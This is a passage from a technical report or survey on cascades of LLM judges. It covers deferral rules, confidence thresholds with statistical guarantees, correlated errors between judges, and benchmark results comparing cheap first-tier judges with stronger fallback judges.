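Suppose the first verdict on a case has probability *p*₁ of being right and the fallback judge's verdict would have probability *p*₂. Let *c* be the price of calling the fallback judge divided by the cost of an error. Keeping the first verdict costs 1 − *p*₁ on average, in units of one error. Escalating costs 1 − *p*₂ + *c*. Escalating is therefore cheaper whenever

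*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*.

The system should escalate a case when *p*₂, the fallback judge's probability of being right, exceeds *p*₁, the first judge's, by more than *c*, the cost of a call divided by the cost of an error. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that this rule has the lowest total cost of any rule for two fixed models. If a call costs 1.2 cents and an error costs 50 cents, *c* is 0.024, so the system should escalate a case if the fallback judge is more than 2.4 percentage points likelier to be right. Chow's rule is the special case in which the fallback judge is always right (*p*₂ = 1), so the condition becomes *p*₁ < 1 − *c*.

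A confidence gate looks only at *p*₁. It makes the same choices as the ideal rule if the cases with the lowest *p*₁ are also the ones with the most to gain, which holds, for example, when the fallback judge is equally accurate on every case. It can go badly wrong otherwise. Suppose a company evaluates poems and mathematical proofs:

| | First judge | Fallback judge | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
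| Poems | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Proofs | 80% | 97% | 17 points |

No threshold on the first judge's confidence produces the right result, which is to escalate the proofs and keep the poems. A threshold of 0.7 does the opposite, and a threshold of 0.9 escalates both.

The JEV results show how much the gain from escalating can vary between kinds of case. GPT-6 was no more accurate than JEV on RewardBench but 14.5 points more accurate on JudgeBench. At 1.2 cents a call, escalating an average JudgeBench case is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 8 cents. Escalating an average RewardBench case isn't worthwhile however much an error costs, though it may be for some individual cases.

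Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the problem on image classifiers. Their first model recognized all kinds of objects. The second was larger but was good mainly at dogs, because they trained it on every dog picture and as little as 2% of the others. The confidence gate sent the second model any picture the first was unsure about, including many that the first was better at classifying. A rule that compared both models' confidence sent the second model dog pictures and was more accurate. When the second model was trained on all the pictures, this rule was only slightly better than the gate.

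Comparing both models' confidence means running both on every case, which a cascade is meant to avoid. So the researchers trained a tiny network to predict, from the first model's output alone, the gain from switching to the second. They trained it using labeled cases on which both models had run, scoring each case +1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. The learned rule beat the confidence gate with the dog specialist, with randomly mislabeled classes, and when some classes were much rarer in training than in the test. It did little better when the second model was good at everything, and in one test it overfitted, doing well on its training data but poorly on new pictures.

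If the labels in the mislabeled classes are random, neither model can predict them, and escalating those cases wastes money. AI judging has a close parallel when human raters are split over two answers. The first judge's confidence should then be low, but the fallback judge may have no better chance of matching the majority. Such a case needs more human opinions, or a record that it is contested.

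The gain also depends on how many errors the judges share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured error correlations on RewardBench and found an average of 0.42 between leading models from different vendors. Between a leading model and an open-weight one (a model whose parameters anyone can download), the average was 0.07. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of cases. With a correlation of 0.42, the second judge would correct about 52% of the first judge's errors, and with 0.07 it would correct about 84%. A cheap open-weight model might therefore be a better first tier than its accuracy alone suggests. However, the pair could still share many high-confidence errors, which the gate wouldn't escalate.

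For most evaluators, a simple table of the judges' accuracy is a safer start than a learned rule. They can run both judges on several hundred labeled cases, group the cases by task and by the first judge's confidence, and compare the judges' accuracy in each group. Escalation is worthwhile only in groups where the fallback judge is clearly more accurate.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The ideal rule requires the true *p*₁ and *p*₂, which nobody knows. Jung and colleagues instead ask only how low the threshold can go while the kept verdicts still agree with people often enough. Their procedure for a single judge has six steps.

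1. Collect a *calibration set*, a random sample of cases with trusted human labels. Most of their experiments used 500. If several people labeled a case, the majority preference counts.
2. Choose the highest acceptable disagreement rate, say 10%, and the acceptable chance δ that the procedure will miss it, also say 10%.
3. Run the judge on the calibration set and record each verdict and its confidence.
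4. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999. Count the cases the judge would keep and how many of those verdicts disagree with the human label.
5. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate.
6. If the bound is within the limit, loosen the threshold slightly and repeat steps 4 and 5. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the judge keeps 200 calibration cases at some threshold and disagrees with people on 12 of them. The measured disagreement rate is 6%, but the true rate may be higher. The exact binomial bound is the highest true rate at which there would still be a 10% chance of seeing 12 or fewer disagreements in 200 cases. Here it is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes a 10% limit. It would pass with up to 14 disagreements.

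The bound depends heavily on the sample size. Three disagreements in 50 is also 6%, but the bound is then about 12.9%. With 120 in 2,000, it is about 6.7%. An evaluator with few labels can therefore keep fewer cheap verdicts, even if the judge is just as good.

The order of the tests matters too. Someone who tried 100 thresholds and picked the loosest one that passed would have 100 chances to accept a bad threshold by luck. When the tests run from strict to loose and stop at the first failure, the procedure can choose a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ.

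In a cascade, this procedure is run on the whole calibration set for the first judge, and on the cases that no earlier judge kept for each later one. δ is divided equally among the judges, so with three judges each gets about 3.3%. At that stricter level, the bound for 12 disagreements in 200 rises to just under 10%, and 13 disagreements would fail.

This design limits hidden errors directly, because the 10% limit applies separately to the cases each tier keeps, so a low error rate in the last tier can't offset a high one in the first. It also differs from the gates in earlier sections because the last judge has a threshold too. If that judge's confidence is too low, the system abstains. The share of cases that receive a verdict is the system's *coverage*.

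The researchers tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on TL;DR. They aimed for 90% agreement with people and repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time with a new random split of the data.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo on everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, keeping confidence of 0.9 or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Three judges, each keeping confidence of 0.9 or more | 64.6% | 0% |
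| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set from the measured rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, full procedure | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Picking 0.9 because it sounds safe is risky. The cascade in the third row used 0.9 and never reached 90% agreement in 1,000 runs. The cascade in the fourth row left out only the margin for luck, and it failed about half the time. The full procedure succeeded at about its guaranteed rate, with coverage only two points lower.

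In the full cascade, GPT-4-turbo issued 43.5% of the verdicts but judged about 69% of all cases, because every case on which the system abstained had also reached it. Any report that counts a strong judge's verdicts instead of its calls similarly understates how much the judge was used.

Simulated annotators can eliminate the savings. In a test on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the target was 85% agreement. With five simulated annotators per judge, the cascade covered 63.2% of cases and cost about 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about each case. With one annotator per judge, it covered 60.9% and cost about two-thirds as much as asking GPT-4-turbo. Both versions met the target in at least 90% of runs, so the choice of threshold mattered much more in this test than the elaborate confidence signal.

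### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee doesn't apply to abstained cases, which made up 44.3% of the TL;DR test. On a set of Chatbot Arena cases, the system tended to abstain on the more contested ones. Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each case, and an average of 90.2% of people agreed with the majority on the kept cases, compared with 81.5% on the abstained ones. This is reassuring, but it also means that a score based only on kept cases covers the easier part of the work. If two chatbots differ mainly on hard questions, such a score could miss most of the difference.

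The guarantee also applies only to average agreement over the kept cases, so it can hold overall but fail for a subgroup. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of 900 English cases and 55% of 100 Welsh ones, its overall agreement is 91%.

The procedure assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases come from the same population. The researchers tried one departure from this, calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and testing on answers from others. With a target of 85%, they still succeeded in 91.0% of runs, though coverage was only 55.4%. This is useful because evaluators constantly judge models that didn't exist when they collected their labels. But the questions still came from the same website, and the test didn't cover a change of language, a new type of task or an update to the judge. An evaluator should collect a new calibration set after any of these. *When Accuracy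 Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task carries over to another.

The labels record human preferences, so the guarantee covers only agreement with those preferences, which may not reflect factual accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who "Nicola Tesla" was. One answer is "A great electrical engineer", and the other is a longer biography that calls Tesla "she" throughout. The judge and all the human raters preferred the biography. That preference is defensible, but a company that wants to measure factual accuracy needs labels from people who checked the facts.

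Finally, δ applies to each calibration separately. An evaluator who accepts a 10% chance of failure and recalibrates every month could expect to set about one bad threshold a year, and could not tell from the procedure which month's threshold was bad.

### Choosing among many candidates

Jung and colleagues' procedure is for judges that compare two answers. In many evaluations, the judge must pick the best of five or ten, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that its confidence is then a much poorer guide to whether the verdict is correct.

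The judge's probabilities must add up to 1, so more candidates leave less for each. More candidates also make it more likely that several are nearly as good as the best. Suppose the judge compares ten answers in each of two cases. In the first, it gives the top two 0.45 and 0.44. In the second, it gives the top answer 0.40 and each of the others about 0.07. A threshold of 0.42 on the top probability accepts the first verdict, even though two answers are nearly tied, and escalates the second, where one answer clearly stands out.

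The researchers measured this by checking how often the stricter of two thresholds had lower agreement with people than the looser one. A rate of 50% would mean the threshold was no guide to agreement. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, the rate was 14% with five candidates and 34% with 20.

Their repair is to make a shortlist first and choose from it second.

The system first runs the judge on a calibration set and records how highly the judge ranked the answer that people preferred. It then picks a shortlist length *k* long enough to include the preferred answer in a fraction 1 − α of cases. With 99 calibration cases and α at 10%, *k* is the 90th smallest recorded rank. If the preferred answer was in the judge's top three in 90 of the 99 cases, a shortlist of three is enough. This is a form of *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that use a calibration set to build sets of answers with a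 known chance of containing the right one.

The system then measures the *margin*, the gap between the judge's scores for its chosen answer and the next-best answer on the shortlist. It keeps the verdict if the margin is large enough and otherwise escalates the case or abstains. To set the cutoff, it tests margin thresholds from strict to loose as before, using only calibration cases whose shortlist contains people's favorite. This limits the error rate on such cases to ε. In the example above, the margin is 0.01 in the near coin toss and 0.33 in the case with a clear winner.

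A verdict is right only if people's favorite is on the shortlist and the judge picks it. Multiplying the chances of these two steps gives the paper's bound, which is that the judge agrees with people on at least (1 − ε)(1 − α) of kept cases, where ε and α are the maximum error rates of the two steps. If both are 10%, the bound is 81%. An evaluator who wants 90% would need both at about 5%.

This multiplication needs an extra assumption, because the shortlist's 1 − α is an average over all cases and the bound applies only to kept cases. Suppose the shortlist contains the favorite in 900 of 1,000 cases and the gate keeps 500. If all 100 failures are among those 500, the shortlist is right for only 80% of kept cases, and the bound falls to 72%. The researchers therefore assume that the shortlist is at least as reliable when the margin is large. This was approximately true in their data and is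 intuitive, but it isn't guaranteed. An evaluator can check it by comparing the shortlist's success rate on kept calibration cases with its rate on all calibration cases.

Each of the five cascades tested on TL;DR, with ten candidates and a target of 81%, met that target in more than 90% of 1,000 random splits.

| Judges | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 64% | 95.8% |
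| Qwen2.5-7B, then 32B, then 72B | 78% | 93.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 70% | 96.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, then 70B, then GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 94.2% |

Putting weaker judges in front increased coverage, since each case had three chances to get a confident verdict. Li, Zhou and colleagues write that the strongest model handled fewer than 30% of cases in every three-judge cascade, but that figure is its share of the verdicts. In the last cascade in the table, it also judged the 19% of cases that ended in abstention, so it judged about 42% of all cases.

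The comparison with the older method is less convincing. Without the shortlist, the paper's cascades met the target in only 64% to 68% of runs. This is surprising, because testing a fixed list of thresholds, from strict to loose, keeps the chance of failure to at most δ however erratic the confidence figure is, and a poor confidence figure should mainly reduce coverage. Some of the single-judge results without a shortlist also contradict each other. For Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, the paper gives an average agreement of 74% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, but reports that 47.6% of runs exceeded 81%. With that average and spread, no more than about one run in seven could have exceeded 81%. Anyone relying on this comparison should repeat it first, though the shortlist may well help as much as the paper claims.

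### Accuracy targets in database queries

*Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki, 2026) describes another way to set thresholds, developed in database research. A user wants every document that fits a description, such as medical abstracts about trials in children. Running a large language model on every document would be slow, so the system uses a cascade.

The user sets an accuracy target for the whole collection, and the system counts the large model's answers as correct by definition, so the cheap tier can be less accurate than the target. With 10,000 documents and a 90% target, the cheap tier can make all 1,000 of the allowed errors. On a collection of biomedical abstracts, the large model labeled an average of about 2,080 documents per query. The cheap tier could therefore be wrong on 1,000 of the other 7,920, or 12.6%, and the system would still meet the target.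 The more cases a system escalates, the less accurate its cheap verdicts have to be. An evaluator who cares about hidden errors should set the target on the cases the cheap tier keeps, as Jung and colleagues do.

Treating the large model's answers as correct also hides its mistakes. If the large model is right on 90% of documents and the cascade agrees with it on 90%, the cascade's true accuracy could be anywhere between 80% and 100%.

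The more useful idea is how Kim and colleagues allow for chance in the measured error rates. They divide the labeled documents that the cheap tier would keep into 20 ranges by confidence. In each range, they estimate the error rate as 94% of the measured rate plus 6% of an exact upper bound. If the measured rate is 4% and the bound is 15%, the estimate is about 4.7%. This safety margin shrinks to almost nothing as the number of labels in a range grows. They then multiply each estimate by the number of unlabeled documents in that range, add up the expected errors, and choose the threshold that escalates the fewest documents while keeping the total within the error budget.

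This gives up the formal guarantee, because 6% of an upper bound may be lower than the true value. In practice, the full system still met a 90% target on 19 of 20 queries in each of three collections, and missed by less than one percentage point on the others. It was also 1.6 to 2 times faster than the best earlier method on each collection. One of those earlier methods, which uses a full upper bound in every range, met the target on all 20 queries in two collections but on only 17 in the third. The faster method is probably the better choice for searching documents, but giving up the guarantee to save some calls is hard to justify in a safety evaluation.

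The researchers' system begins by grouping similar documents and having the large model label a sample from each group, with extra samples from groups that turn out to be mixed. It reuses those labels to train a small classifier, but not to set the classifier's threshold, because they over-represent difficult documents. Labels from an AI judge's escalated cases also over-represent difficult cases, so an evaluator can't use them as a calibration set.

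## Comparing the cascade with the strongest judge alone

Even when a threshold meets its accuracy target, the cascade can be less accurate than using the fallback judge for every case. The fallback judge decides the escalated cases either way, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases the cascade doesn't escalate.

### Gains and losses on kept cases

On a kept case, the first tier's verdict stands in for the one the fallback judge would have given. If both verdicts are right, or both are wrong, accuracy stays the same. The cascade gains a correct verdict where the first tier is right and the fallback judge would have been wrong, and loses one where the reverse holds. With *G* gains and *L* losses among *N* cases in total,

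cascade accuracy − fallback accuracy = (*G* − *L*)/*N*.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the first tier keeps 700 and gets 35 of them wrong. Suppose the fallback judge would get 28 of those 700 wrong, and 20 of the 28 are shared errors.

| 700 kept cases | Fallback judge right | Fallback judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First tier right | 657 | 8 |
| First tier wrong | 15 | 20 |

The cascade scores 93.5%, 0.7 points below the fallback judge's 94.2%. It corrects 8 verdicts that the fallback judge gets wrong, but misses 15 that the fallback judge gets right. Both systems make the same 30 errors on escalated cases.

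Subtracting the first tier's 35 errors from the fallback judge's 28 gives the same −7, so an evaluator can calculate the difference from the two error rates on kept cases alone. The full table also shows that the difference rests on only 23 cases where exactly one judge is right, the first tier in 8 and the fallback judge in 15. If the two judges were equally good on kept cases, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. A test on 1,000 labeled cases therefore couldn't establish that this cascade is worse than its fallback judge.

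To get these four counts, an evaluator has to run both judges on the same labeled cases.

### What shared errors change

If the two judges' errors were independent, the fallback judge would miss 4% of the first tier's 35 errors, which is one or two cases instead of 20. Compared with the fallback judge alone, the cascade would then gain about 27 correct verdicts and lose about 34, so it would still end seven behind. As long as each judge's error rate on the kept cases is fixed, the number of errors they share doesn't change this difference.

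They do limit what a better gate could achieve. A perfect gate would escalate the 15 cases that the cascade now loses and keep the 8 that it gains. That would put the cascade 0.8 points ahead of the fallback judge, compared with about 2.7 points if the errors were independent. A large overlap therefore makes it easier to save money without losing accuracy, but harder to make two judges together more accurate than either alone.

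Two judges who are often wrong will sometimes be wrong together, so a raw count of shared errors can mislead unless it is compared with the number that chance would produce. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was wrong on 24 of 350 pairs (about 7%), but on 15 of the 75 pairs that JEV misjudged (20%). JEV was right on the other 9 pairs that GPT-6 misjudged. Li and colleagues calculate that a gate that always picked the right judge would score 95.7%, so choosing between these two judges could improve on GPT-6's 93.1% by at most 2.6 points.

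Wrong labels can also make judges appear to share errors. If two judges correctly reject an answer that the benchmark labels as correct, both are scored as making the same mistake. This happened often on HaluEval. A person who did not know the labels or the judges' verdicts reviewed 26 answers that both JEV and GPT-6 had misjudged according to the labels, and found that the evidence did not support the label for 24 of them.

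Genuine overlap in errors seems to be common among language models, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite two earlier studies of it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different providers. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Using a fallback judge from a different provider may therefore help less than expected, and the benefit could shrink as both judges improve.

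### JEV in front of GPT-6

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed published test of a confidence gate for AI judges. They compared JEV with sixteen other judges and then simulated cascades in which JEV judged first. JEV judged each pair of answers in both orders, and its confidence was the average of the two probabilities. GPT-6 judged only the escalated pairs, in one order.

The rule for choosing a threshold was fixed before any test results were examined. It gave a threshold of 0.9 on 96 separate pairs. The cascade was then scored on 1,610 held-out pairs.

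| Held-out pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |

Overall, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of the cost. It gave 17 more correct verdicts than GPT-6 on RewardBench and two fewer on JudgeBench. The loss on JudgeBench is too small to distinguish from chance.

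Adding a cheaper judge can improve on the strongest judge alone because the two make some different mistakes. Across all 1,500 RewardBench pairs in the study, JEV was right on 60 that GPT-6 missed, and GPT-6 was right on 54 that JEV missed. Most of JEV's errors were among its less confident verdicts, so the gate kept many of the correct verdicts on pairs GPT-6 missed and escalated many of JEV's mistakes.

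The overall figure depends heavily on the mixture of cases. If the cascade's lead on RewardBench and its deficit on JudgeBench held, it would fall behind GPT-6 once pairs like JudgeBench's made up more than about 63% of the work. An earlier version of the paper used only 510 of these pairs, 53% of them from JudgeBench. On that sample, the same cascade with the same threshold was 0.6 points less accurate than GPT-6 and cost 57% as much. It did slightly worse than GPT-6 even on the sample's 240 RewardBench pairs. Its whole advantage came from the 1,100 RewardBench pairs that Li and colleagues added later.

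The cascade's advantage on RewardBench also depends on the benchmark's labels being correct. Without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, a team member judged every pair in a 400-pair subset where JEV or GPT-6 had disagreed with the label. Where the two judges disagreed with each other, the team member sided with GPT-6 on 17 pairs and JEV on 5, and was undecided on 7. Some of the cascade's apparent gains may therefore be cases where GPT-6 was right and the label was wrong. It is safer to conclude that the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy than that it improved on it.

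### The choice of fallback judge

GPT-6 was the most expensive judge in the study but not always the most accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, cost half as much and scored 91.1% on the 4,850 public benchmark items, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6. A cascade from JEV to GPT-6 scored 90.2% on the same items. Replacing GPT-6 with GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have improved accuracy more than putting JEV in front of GPT-6.

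JEV followed by GPT-5.6 scored 91.2%, just above GPT-5.6 alone, and cost 17% as much as GPT-6 alone. Li and colleagues got that result with a threshold of 0.9, which they examined after collecting the data. The threshold they had fixed in advance for GPT-5.6 did much worse.

That threshold was 0.7. On the held-out RewardBench pairs, the cascade scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6. On JudgeBench it escalated only 28.5% of pairs and scored 4.8 points lower than GPT-5.6, with 13 fewer correct verdicts out of 270. The two results nearly cancel, so the overall difference of −0.1 points makes the cascade look successful despite its loss on JudgeBench. The 96 pairs used to choose the threshold included only 32 from JudgeBench, too few to reveal the problem.

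Other first tiers failed in the same way. Li and colleagues replaced JEV with each of seven other inexpensive or open-weight models, keeping GPT-6 as the fallback judge. With Gemini 3 Flash first, the cascade was 0.5 points ahead of GPT-6 alone on RewardBench and 4.4 points behind on JudgeBench. With Skywork, a small model that scores each answer separately, the cascade was 2.8 points ahead and 6.7 behind. With GPT-4.1 mini, it lost less than a point on either benchmark, but the model was so rarely confident that the cascade cost 98% as much as GPT-6 alone on JudgeBench. A good first tier has lower confidence when it is wrong, and high confidence often enough to save money.

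### How many labels a threshold needs

These failures come partly from the rule for choosing the threshold. Li and colleagues score each labeled case +1 if only the cascade gets it right, −1 if only the fallback judge does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the cascade's lead in accuracy over the fallback judge. Their first rule, the *point rule*, picks the threshold that escalates the fewest cases with a measured loss of no more than two points.

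Their second rule, the *lower-bound rule*, allows for luck in the sample. It subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the average and requires the result to be no worse than −2 points. If a threshold produces two losses and no gains in 100 labeled cases, the measured loss is exactly two points, so the threshold passes the point rule. But it fails the lower-bound rule, because its lower bound is −4.3 points. Even a threshold with one loss and no gains fails, with a lower bound of −2.6 points.

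To compare the rules, the researchers ran 2,000 trials. In each trial, they drew a labeled sample from their 1,850 preference pairs, used it to choose a threshold, and tested that threshold on the remaining pairs. The table shows the share of trials in which the cascade scored more than two points below GPT-6.

| Rule | 48 labels | 96 labels | 192 labels | 384 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point rule, one threshold | 39.7% | 44.0% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
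| Point rule, a threshold per benchmark | 11.8% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| Lower-bound rule, one threshold | 6.6% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Lower-bound rule, a threshold per benchmark | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

More labels did not fix the point rule with a single threshold. The rule selects the cheapest threshold with an estimated loss of at most two points, so with more labels the true loss gets closer to two points and exceeds it in about half of the draws. The lower-bound rule avoids this by leaving a margin.

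Using a separate threshold for each benchmark was safer and cheaper than using a single one. With 96 labels and the lower-bound rule, the typical cascade cost 34% as much as GPT-6 when the thresholds were separate and 42% as much when there was only one. A single threshold has to be strict enough for JudgeBench, so it wastes money on RewardBench, where few of JEV's verdicts need escalating. These simulations draw the samples and the test pairs from the same pool, so the failure rates would probably be higher for a team whose future cases differ from its labeled ones.

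The lower-bound rule is unreliable when a sample contains no gains and no losses, because the standard error is then zero and the cascade appears certain to match the fallback judge. With no losses in 100 cases, the true loss rate could still be almost 3% at the same 95% confidence level. An exact binomial bound, like the one Jung and colleagues use for their thresholds, would require about 149 labeled cases without a loss to rule out a two-point loss. An evaluator who can't accept a two-point loss should collect at least that many for each kind of work.

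### A live test on new work

Most of these results come from simulations on stored verdicts. Li and colleagues also ran the cascade live on two sets of pairs they expected to be hard for JEV, and they wrote down the procedure before making any calls. The first set came from PPE, a benchmark in which each pair has a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model to a question in science, mathematics, programming or a similar field. The second was a part of JudgeBench they had not used before. They chose each threshold with the lower-bound rule on 100 labeled pairs and tested it on the rest.

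| | PPE (400 pairs) | JudgeBench (170 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| JEV alone | 78.2% | 70.9% |
| Cascade | 88.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-6 alone | 88.2% | 94.7% |
| Escalated | 67.8% | 89.4% |
| Cost relative to GPT-6 alone | 69.3% | 91.0% |

The cascade matched GPT-6 exactly on both PPE and JudgeBench. On PPE, the cascade ended two verdicts ahead on questions of expert knowledge, one behind on mathematics and one behind on following formatting instructions, so the gains and losses canceled out. On JudgeBench, JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on every kept pair.

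The cascade and GPT-6 alone tied exactly on 570 pairs, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.7 to +0.7 points. This is good evidence that the cascade wasn't much worse, though it doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate. The cascade saved much less money here than on ordinary preferences. Over both sets, it escalated 74% of pairs and cost about three-quarters as much as GPT-6 alone.

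Most of the cascade's speed advantage disappeared too. In an earlier live run on familiar pairs, where the gate escalated just under half, the cascade's median time per pair was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6. In the new test, the medians were 1.87 seconds for the cascade and 1.91 seconds for GPT-6, because an escalated pair has to wait for both judges.

The looser threshold of 0.9 would have reduced the cost to 62% of GPT-6's and lost 0.5 points overall. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious an error is, but the choice should rest on a test like this one rather than on RewardBench, where the same threshold lost no points.

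### When the first tier is confidently misled

A strict threshold helps only if the first tier's confidence falls when it makes a mistake. Polished wrong answers weaken the link between its confidence and its mistakes. RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers but not their content, includes pairs in which the worse answer is written more elaborately than the better one. On a sample of 500 prompts, Li and colleagues found that JEV scored 85.4% when the two answers had the same style and 76.6% when the worse one was more elaborate. GPT-6's score fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%.

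JEV also remained confident in many of these mistakes. When its confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 7.9% of the pairs with an elaborate wrong answer, compared with 1.5% of the pairs with an elaborate better answer. Escalating only the pairs below 0.9 would therefore make the cascade score a full point below GPT-6 on the misleading pairs, though slightly above it when the styles match. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would eliminate the loss but escalate 76% of the misleading pairs.

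This kind of error matters to anyone who uses a cascade to compare or train chatbots. A model that learns to write more elaborate answers could make JEV both more confident and less accurate, so a threshold that was safe when the evaluator set it could become too loose.

JEV's confidence was useless on free-form prose with no reference to check against, and the two other judges that Li and colleagues tried there were little better at the task. GPT-5.4 matched 56.0% of the human labels and GPT-4.1 mini matched 54.0%, compared with 53.5% for JEV, and both were even more confident on average. If neither judge in a cascade can do the task, escalation costs more and still gives a bad verdict. The evaluator needs to provide reference material or use human judges.

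### Grading against rubrics

Rao and Callison-Burch reached a more pessimistic conclusion about cascades. They put JEV, and separately Perplexity's Decider, in front of three fairly cheap language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges graded about 5,000 items, each pairing a piece of work with one rubric criterion. The items came from seven public benchmarks, which the researchers divided into nine panels. Two panels had yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven mostly used levels, such as a grammar score from 1 to 5.

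JEV did well as a replacement for these language models. In 27 comparisons, one for each language model on each panel, it was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The Decider was ahead in eight and behind in five.

The results were worse when the researchers combined the judges. They replayed cascades from the recorded verdicts and compared each one with the *best single judge* on its panel, which could be a language model or the decision model with the question asked in a different form. They chose the threshold on a random half of the work, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over 50 such splits. The table shows these results for cascades that start with JEV. The last column gives the cost of a cascade tuned to match the most accurate language model, relative to that model's cost.

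| Panel | Best single judge | Cascade minus best single judge | Cost when matching the best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | 81.0% | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 79.6% | +1.5 | 15.6% |
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 29.8% | −0.1 | 99.8% |
| FED (single dialogue turns) | 70.7% | −7.3 | 45.5% |
| FED (whole dialogues) | 59.7% | −0.9 | 77.9% |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 54.3% | −0.9 | 35.6% |
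| LFQA (long answers) | 71.5% | +0.6 | 39.0% |
| USR (replies, Topical-Chat) | 70.6% | −0.7 | 47.5% |
| USR (replies, PersonaChat) | 74.6% | +0.8 | 31.3% |

The cascade did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine panels, and its largest gain was 1.5 points. Choosing the threshold with the answers known in advance raised that gain to only 2.0 points. The researchers also tried having the language models read a whole rubric at once or reason for longer. With these models as the fallback, the largest gain for any JEV-first cascade was 2.7 points, again with the answers known in advance.

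The 7.3-point loss on single dialogue turns is weaker evidence against the cascade than it appears, because the best single judge there was also JEV, prompted to give a score on a scale. The cascade asked JEV to choose among labeled options, which was less accurate on that panel. The loss is a reason to test different ways of prompting the cheap judge before adding a second one.

The savings were much more consistent. On seven of the nine panels, a cascade could match the most accurate language model for less than half its cost. That fell to four panels when the language models graded the whole rubric at once, which made them cheaper to run alone. On the essay panel, a cascade saved almost nothing because nearly every item had to go to the language model. JEV gave only 13.4% of the essay items the same level as the human raters, and its confidence did not help identify which ones.

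### Why the cascades gained so little

The language models usually repeated JEV's most confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels that used levels and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same 84 items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

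The 50.3% baseline is higher than random guessing would give because it accounts for the judges' harshness. Two judges that each give a 3 to half of all essays that deserve a 4 would often make the same mistake, even without misreading the same essays. The researchers therefore checked how often each language model gave that wrong level on other items with the same criterion and the same human label. The overlap on JEV's confident errors was almost twice that rate, so a shared tendency to grade low can't explain all of it.

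It is less clear that the judges were wrong. Six of the seven panels had several human raters per item, and 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors on those panels were on items where the raters disagreed. The label for such an item is the rounded average of the raters' levels, so a judge that gives a different level may still match one of the raters. On the essay panel, almost half of the averages fell exactly between two levels, so those labels depended on the researchers' decision to round halves up. Even so, escalating these verdicts would rarely have brought them closer to the labels.

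The three language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, but the Decider was more accurate than any of them on the essay and HelpSteer2 panels. Its cascade beat the fallback judge by 17.4 points on the essays and 8.9 on HelpSteer2, but on the essays the Decider alone did better than the cascade. Across all nine panels and the same variations in how the language models graded, no cascade that started with the Decider beat the best single judge by more than 1.7 points.

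Stronger fallback judges from the same three vendors did not change this much. Even with thresholds chosen knowing the answers, no cascade using them beat the best single judge from either price tier by more than 1.7 points. One cascade on HelpSteer2 appeared to gain 3.7 points, but only in comparison with the more expensive judges, which did poorly on that panel. A cascade can look good on such a panel just because the single judges are weak. Giving every HelpSteer2 reply the same level without reading it would have scored 60.0%, higher than JEV and all three of the original language models.

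### Reconciling the two studies

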